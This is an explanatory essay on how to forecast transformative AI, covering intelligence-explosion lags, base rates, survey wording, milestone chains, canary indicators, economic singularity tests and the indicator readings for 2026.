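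An explosion limited to software could avoid this constraint if it needed few extra chips, so the dispute again depends on the measurements that Whitfill and Wu could not settle. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. They think an acceleration in narrow abilities is more likely in the near term, and that it could bring rapid advances in mathematics and programming alongside slow progress in messier fields. Both sides would then be partly right, because there would be a real explosion but most people's work would continue much as before.

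### The lag between automated research and wide effects

The choice between one turning point and several therefore depends mainly on the assumed lag between AI being able to do AI research alone and AI changing most people's lives. Neither side usually gives a number for this lag.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI takes over AI research at the start of 2029 and that progress becomes ten times faster by the middle of 2030, as in the calculation by Chan and colleagues. If wide effects follow within a year, a historian could reasonably call this one event and date it to about 2030. If they take 15 years, research changes in 2029 but the economy doesn't change until 2044, and much else will have happened in between. The order can also be reversed, as on Forethought's turbocharged path, where AI transforms the economy before the explosion.

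*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes a similar test. AI continues an established pattern of technological change if labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years, and breaks with that pattern if it overwhelms them within months. Makrehchi adds that no past transition was a strict singularity. Writing took centuries to spread and printing took decades, and people eventually found ways to govern what followed. But neither technology could do research, so this history is little guide to how long governance would lag after an intelligence explosion.

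Both short and long lags have some support. The precedent of electricity suggests a long one, and Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time. But Forethought expects people to adopt some uses quickly once they work well enough.

The lag will also differ by field. It could be close to zero for attacks on computer networks, a few years for software firms and much longer for new medicines. A single intelligence explosion inside AI companies could therefore change society at several different times. Since Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effects on society, several dates are more likely than one on present evidence, even if an intelligence explosion is coming. A single date would be right only if superintelligence could shorten nearly all of these lags at once, which none of the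 estimates of r measures.

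## Writing the forecast and choosing indicators

If an intelligence explosion and its effects on society could come years apart, "transformative AI by 2040" is too vague a forecast. A usable forecast includes a list of the changes it covers, the probability of each, and the measurements, chosen in advance, that would alter those probabilities. It also needs a starting point, which could come from past transitions.

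### How far the base rate moves

The shifts to farming and industry are two transitions in about 12,000 years, a rate of about 1.7% per century. A forecaster who starts from that rate will think it very unlikely that AI brings a third transition this century.

The figure is uncertain, though. Even if transitions came at random and at a constant rate, the 95% interval from two cases would run from about 0.2% to 6% a century. The figure also depends on the starting date. Starting 12,000 years ago, just before farming began, guarantees that the count includes an early transition. Counting from the first *Homo sapiens*, about 300,000 years ago, gives 0.07% a century, and counting from 1700 gives about 30%.

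Centuries may also be the wrong unit. If larger economies innovate faster, it might be fairer to count how often the economy has doubled. In Roodman's estimates, world output doubled about 16 times between 10,000 BC and 2019. Two transitions in 16 doublings is 12.5% per doubling. At recent rates the economy doubles about every 20 years, so a century contains five doublings, and the chance of at least one transition is

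1 − (1 − 0.125)⁵ ≈ 49%

Hanson's growth modes go back to 2 million BC and contain about 26 doublings, and the same calculation with his figures gives 33%.

To know which unit is right, a forecaster would need a theory of what causes transitions, but the transitions to farming and industry don't seem to have shared a cause. The choice of unit can change the forecast greatly. Counting by centuries gives about a 1 in 600 chance of a transition in a single decade, while counting by doublings gives about 1 in 15. If the forecaster then found evidence from AI that was 50 times as likely with a transition coming that decade as without one, the first estimate would rise to 8% and the second to 78%.

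It therefore makes sense to do the calculation both ways and report both results. If they are this far apart, the evidence about AI is too weak to make up for not knowing the base rate, and a single precise number would mostly reflect the choice of unit.

### One question in two wordings

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, and its results show how much the wording of a forecast matters. It asks some researchers when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply. Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the second event should come no later than the first, but in every survey researchers put it more than 50 years later.

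The table gives the years by which researchers thought each event had a 50% chance of happening. The estimates from 2016 come from Karnofsky's *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, and those from 2022 and 2023 come from Sarma and colleagues. The newest come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
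|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The newest survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024, so it can't show what they think of the models of 2026. According to Portfolio, about 10% of the nearly 20,000 people who received an invitation replied, and the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

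Nobody has fully explained the gap. Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* suggests that the word "automation" makes people think of machines in actual use, even though the survey told them to consider only what would be feasible. Karnofsky concludes that researchers weren't thinking very hard about the questions, because in 2016 they dated the automation of AI research to about 2104, 43 years after their date for every task, although AI research is itself a task. Both explanations could be right, and in either case "researchers expect human-level AI in the 2040s" is a misleading summary unless it includes the question they answered.

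The headline dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts then have to fit a curve to each set of answers and combine the curves, and that both steps take judgement. For example, if three researchers give 2030, 2040 and 2100 as their central dates, the median is 2040 but the mean is 2057.

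The forecasting platform Metaculus has two questions about AGI. In late July 2026, its users' central dates were August 2028 for the first "weakly general" system and October 2032 for the first general one. To meet the weaker definition, a system must pass language tests, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The stronger definition also requires, among other things, a robot that can assemble a model car. Neither definition requires any effect on the economy, so a forecaster of transformative AI can't use either date without adjusting it.

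Different definitions also make it hard to tell whether opinion has changed. A survey from 2012 and 2013, included in Convergence Analysis's review, gave a central estimate of 2040 for machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. That is two years earlier than the latest AI Impacts date, although most forecasters have since moved their dates earlier. The older survey used a less demanding definition and had different respondents.

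A forecast can also avoid an argument over definitions by naming a judge. A 2022 forecasting tournament asked for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would believe that AGI exists by certain years. For 2050, the median answer was 21% among superforecasters, who have good records on short-term questions, and 46% among AI specialists. The question is easy to settle as long as someone can ask Bostrom, but forecasters have to predict his opinion as well as AI progress.

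### Replacing one date with linked milestones

A forecaster who has fixed the wording can replace a single date with several milestones and estimate how likely each is if the earlier ones happen. As an invented example, take these three:

- **Automated AI research:** by the end of 2035, an outside auditor confirms that AI chose and ran all the experiments behind a leading company's newest model.
- **Wide job substitution:** by the end of 2040, AI does without human help the tasks that filled more than half of all paid working hours in 2025.
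- **Explosive growth:** by the end of 2045, world output grows by more than 30% in a single year.

Suppose the forecaster gives the first event a 70% chance, the second a 50% chance if the first happens, and the third a 35% chance if both happen. The last column shows the result if the two conditional probabilities were 90% instead.

| Milestone | Chance, given the earlier ones | Chance of reaching this point | The same with links of 90% |
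|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Wide job substitution | 50% | 35% | 63% |
| Explosive growth | 35% | 12% | 57% |

The forecaster is fairly confident about automated research but sees only a 12% chance that all three events happen. They also see a 35% chance that AI takes over its own research by 2035 but most people's work still hasn't changed much by 2040. A forecast of "Transformative AI by 2035, 70%" would leave out both figures. If each link were 90% likely to hold, automated research would lead to the other two events about four times in five, and a single date would be good enough.

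The chain gives the chance that all three milestones occur, which is lower than the total chance of the later ones. Job substitution could also come without automated research, for example through ordinary improvements by human researchers. If that has a 20% chance in the remaining 30% of cases, it adds 6 percentage points and raises the total chance of wide job substitution to 41%.

Chains can also make almost anything look unlikely. Five links at 80% each multiply to 33%, so a sceptic can lower a forecast just by dividing the same event into more steps. The forecaster should have a reason for each link and estimate its probability as if the earlier milestones had already happened. In this example, that means estimating how fast jobs would change in a world where AI already does AI research, which may be much faster than they are changing now.

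The date of the first milestone also matters. If research is automated in 2028, jobs have 12 years to change before the second deadline in 2040, but if it takes until 2035, they have only five. A more careful forecast would give a range for the lag between milestones instead of a single percentage.

Experts seem to agree more about the first milestone, automated AI research, than about what it would lead to. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. The researchers broadly agreed that AI agents would get better at coding, then at mathematics and eventually at developing AI on their own. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.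 The sample is small, but it suggests that a forecast that stops at automated research leaves out most of what experts dispute.

### Three proposals for what to forecast

The AI Futures Project already publishes a chain of milestones, in this order: an Automated Coder, an AI that surpasses the best human AI researchers, one at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence. This is clearly better than a single date for AGI, because readers can see which step causes a delay when the group changes its forecast. However, every milestone is an ability, so a forecast of transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense still has to add the links from those abilities to work, growth and government.

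In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should hold a wide range of dates rather than a short or long timeline. Well-informed experts disagree, and anyone who adopts a narrow range must assume that many of them are wrong. The experts' own ranges are also much wider than their headline dates suggest. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and is known for short timelines, thought the third milestone in the project's chain was most likely to arrive in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

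Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He argues for publishing the whole range because most people treat a named year as a deadline after which they can say the forecast was wrong, and because people plan badly around a single date. In Kokotajlo's forecast, the milestone is most likely to fall in the next American presidential term, at 35%, but that leaves a 65% chance that it falls in another.

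A broad range is probably right for most people, but they still need to define the event. Ord counts an AI as transformative if it could take over the world, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the rate of technological progress. These could happen decades apart. Some of the width of his range may therefore come from uncertainty about what he is forecasting. A separate range for each milestone would show how much.

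Early in 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has produced several influential AI forecasts, proposed a much more definite milestone in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. The milestone is a self-sufficient population of AI systems, which could maintain its power stations and chip factories and keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

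Cotra's proposal makes it harder to hide disagreements, since two people can both say that AGI is already here while one of them finds her forecast absurd. The milestone depends on use as well as ability. AI that could run a power station doesn't count until enough robots are in place to do it. Cotra expects the lag between ability and use to be probably no more than a couple of years inside the AI industry, because AI companies have strong reasons to automate themselves.

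Nobody can run the test for Cotra's milestone, and she expects a period in which people still do a few jobs and nobody knows how essential they are. A forecaster could substitute something measurable, such as whether a chip factory has run for a month with no staff on site, although that would cover only one part of the supply chain. Her milestone also fits a particular concern, whether AI could survive after killing everyone. An economist forecasting wages would need a different milestone.

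### Choosing what to watch

Each link in a forecast needs its own indicators. Karnofsky compares a good indicator to the temperature of water that hasn't started to bubble. The water looks the same at 70°F and 150°F, but someone with a thermometer who knows that water boils at 212°F can see how far there is to go. He doubts that forecasters can use "how impressive AI is" in this way. Computers beat the best human chess players in 1997, long before they could reliably tell dogs from cats in pictures, and AI researchers still disagree radically about which results matter.

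A trend in AI capability is hard to turn into a date for AGI because nobody knows the threshold it has to reach. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from July 2026, Ord points out that even a perfect forecast of this trend wouldn't show which horizon corresponds to AGI. Suppose the horizon is 16 hours and doubles every four months. It would reach a working month after about 14 months, a working year after 28, and a 40-year career after 49. Choosing a career rather than a month as the threshold would move the date by nearly three years, or by about five if the horizon doubled every seven months.

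An endpoint is easier to propose for automated research. Chan and colleagues report that, in some tentative extrapolations, AI will by mid-2028 complete research projects that take people months. A forecaster could check that directly, but would still have to decide whether completing such projects amounts to doing the whole job, since choosing which projects are worth starting may be harder.

#### Mapping the canaries

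Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a method for choosing indicators in *Artificial Canaries* (2021). They take the name from the birds that miners carried to detect poisonous gas. The method has three steps:

1. Ask experts which milestones lie between present AI and the event in question.
2. Draw a map of the milestones, with an arrow from one to another wherever progress on the first would make the second possible or more likely.
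3. Look for milestones with many arrows leading out of them. These are the canaries, because reaching one of them should bring progress in many places at once.

Suppose the forecast event is AI replacing workers in many jobs. Experts might say that reliable long-term memory would let an AI manage projects, look after regular clients, learn a firm's habits and train new staff, while the ability to fold laundry would open up few other tasks. Memory would then be the better canary, even if laundry folding made a more impressive demonstration.

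Cremer and Whittlestone's illustrative map for human-level AI included flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and reuse it in new situations. Flexible memory has held up fairly well as an indicator. Planned Obsolescence still named flexible long-term memory and learning on the job among the main weaknesses of AI agents in early 2026.

The method's main strength is that it makes forecasters state their reasoning before the event. But the arrows are only expert opinions, and the experts may all make the same mistake. The method also works best if the obstacles to AI are overcome separately. A general improvement, such as training a larger model on more data, might remove several obstacles at once and leave little time between the canary and the event.

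#### Looking for a singularity in economic data

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus used economic theory to choose his indicators. He asked what patterns should appear in national statistics if computing were about to cause explosive growth.

Economic growth could speed up if people spend a growing share of their income on computing and its products as these get cheaper, because the fastest-improving part of the economy would then come to dominate it. If people instead spend the savings on things that improve slowly, such as nursing care, those things will hold back overall growth.

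The other route runs through production. If machines can easily replace workers, cheaper machines should raise the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. In a standard model,

capital income / labour income = A × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where K/L is the amount of capital per worker, A is a constant and σ measures how easily capital replaces labour. If σ is above 1, more capital raises its owners' share. If σ is below 1, their share falls, because workers become the scarce input.

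Suppose capital earns a third of national income and σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is 1.25. For capital's share to reach 80%, the ratio of capital's income to labor's has to rise eightfold, which takes 15 doublings of capital per worker. If σ is 2, it takes only six. If capital per worker doubled every ten years, the rise would take 150 years in the first case and 60 in the second.

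Most of Nordhaus's tests for a singularity came out negative, and he concluded that one wasn't near. For example, productivity growth wasn't accelerating. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock had both risen, as the theory requires, but so slowly that a singularity still looked many decades away.

His data predates the current generation of AI, so the tests are worth repeating. A rising capital share would be good evidence that AI was replacing workers across the economy. Negative results should lower the estimate for near-term explosive growth much more than the estimate for automated research, which might not show up in national statistics at all.

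### What the indicators showed in 2026

Five series cover the links in the invented forecast reasonably well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) tracks AI ability, and OpenAI's revenue shows what customers will pay. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports answers to a US Census question about AI adoption. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compares the employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI with that of their peers. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes world growth figures in its *World Economic Outlook*.

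| Indicator | Earlier reading | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon for a leading model | 3.6 hours (GPT-5, August 2025) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026) |
| OpenAI's revenue, as a yearly rate | Over $20 billion (2025) | Over $40 billion (August 2026) |
| Share of US firms using AI | 18% | 22%, eight months later (2026) |
| Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs, compared with peers | 13% lower (2025) | 19% lower (August 2026) |
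| World economic growth | 3.3% (2024) | 3.2% (2025, as the IMF estimated that October) |

Ability and revenue rose steeply together. Adoption and the employment gap moved in the direction expected if AI were replacing workers, but by much less, and growth didn't change. The figures from inside AI companies also rose steeply. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, by November 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour.

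For the invented forecast, these readings support a fairly high estimate for automated research and a more cautious one for job substitution. They offer no evidence of explosive growth, but they don't rule it out, because in Hanson's model a new growth mode barely shows up in the total until shortly before it takes over.

Each series also has weaknesses. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the fastest-moving indicator is near the limit of what it can measure. A firm counts as using AI whether it has automated a department or occasionally uses AI to draft an email. The employment gap could partly reflect other changes in the industries that hire young programmers, and the paper's title denies that displacement is widespread. Governments publish growth figures late and then revise them.

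Testing AI directly on work tasks fills part of the gap between measures of its ability and measures of employment. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI's output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from American jobs. They wanted to know whether AI improves suddenly on a few tasks at a time (a crashing wave) or gradually on many (a rising tide). In over 60,000 evaluations, they found mostly rising tides. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will complete most text-based tasks at a minimally sufficient standard 88 to 97% of the time by 2030.

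This is encouraging for forecasters because gradual, broad change is much easier to follow than a series of jumps. But Mertens and colleagues chose tasks that a language model could attempt, and a minimally sufficient contract or diagnosis may not be good enough to replace the person who now provides it. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) goes further and calls benchmarks a fundamentally flawed way to anticipate job automation. Its main example is GDPval, a test that OpenAI built from realistic tasks with hundreds of experts. Epoch AI compares relying on such tests to searching under a streetlight because it is easiest to look there.

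A forecaster can use benchmarks as evidence for the first link but require different evidence for the second, such as firms hiring fewer people for a job while producing as much as before. It helps to write down in advance which results would change the forecast and by how much. For example, a forecaster might plan to raise their probability of job substitution from 50% to 60% if the share of firms using AI passes 40% by 2028, and to lower it to 40% if the share is still under 25%.

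### Mistakes and how to spot them

The most common mistake is changing the definition after making the forecast. For example, someone predicts AGI by 2027, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, and in 2027 claims to have been right because a model passes professional exams. Sceptics can make the same mistake by adding a new requirement each time AI meets the last one. Readers can catch either by comparing the forecast's original wording with the wording of the claim that it came true. If the original was too vague to compare, nobody can score the forecast, and that counts against the forecaster.

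A related mistake is to present a forecast of what AI could do as a forecast of what it will do. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord lists this among 14 common errors. He compares a newly created superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate who has never had a job. It might be able to learn to run a large company, but it would lack the experience, relationships and trust that the job requires. He thinks the lag could be anywhere from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. A forecaster makes this mistake by drawing conclusions about employment or growth from test results alone.

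Other forecasters choose their precursors after the event. It is easy to find something that rose before any large change, and studies that look only at past collapses have the same problem. One sign of this is a list in which every indicator turned out to be right. Someone who chose in advance will usually have a few failures, such as an indicator that rose for years with no large change following. The simplest protection is to publish a dated list before the event.

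The hardest mistake to notice is counting the same evidence several times. Suppose a forecaster gives job substitution a 50% chance and then sees a sign that is 1.6 times as likely to appear when substitution is coming as when it isn't. The estimate should rise to 62%. Five independent signs of that strength would raise it to 91%. But longer time horizons, more AI-written code, higher revenue from coding tools and rising benchmark scores may all result from models getting better at programming. If so, the estimate should stay much closer to 62%.

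A forecaster can check for this by asking what would happen to the other indicators if one turned out to be wrong. If METR found a serious error in its time horizons, revenue would be unaffected, so the two are at least partly separate measurements. But if progress in programming stalled, nearly all the indicators would probably stall too, so even a large number of them would be weak evidence about nursing or law.

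Forecasts can be correlated in the same way. Convergence Analysis warns that similar dates may partly reflect information cascades, in which people adopt one another's estimates instead of making their own. Ten forecasts are not independent if the forecasters have all read the same influential report. A reader can ask each forecaster what evidence would have led to a different date. If they all name the same trend, their forecasts should count as little more than one.
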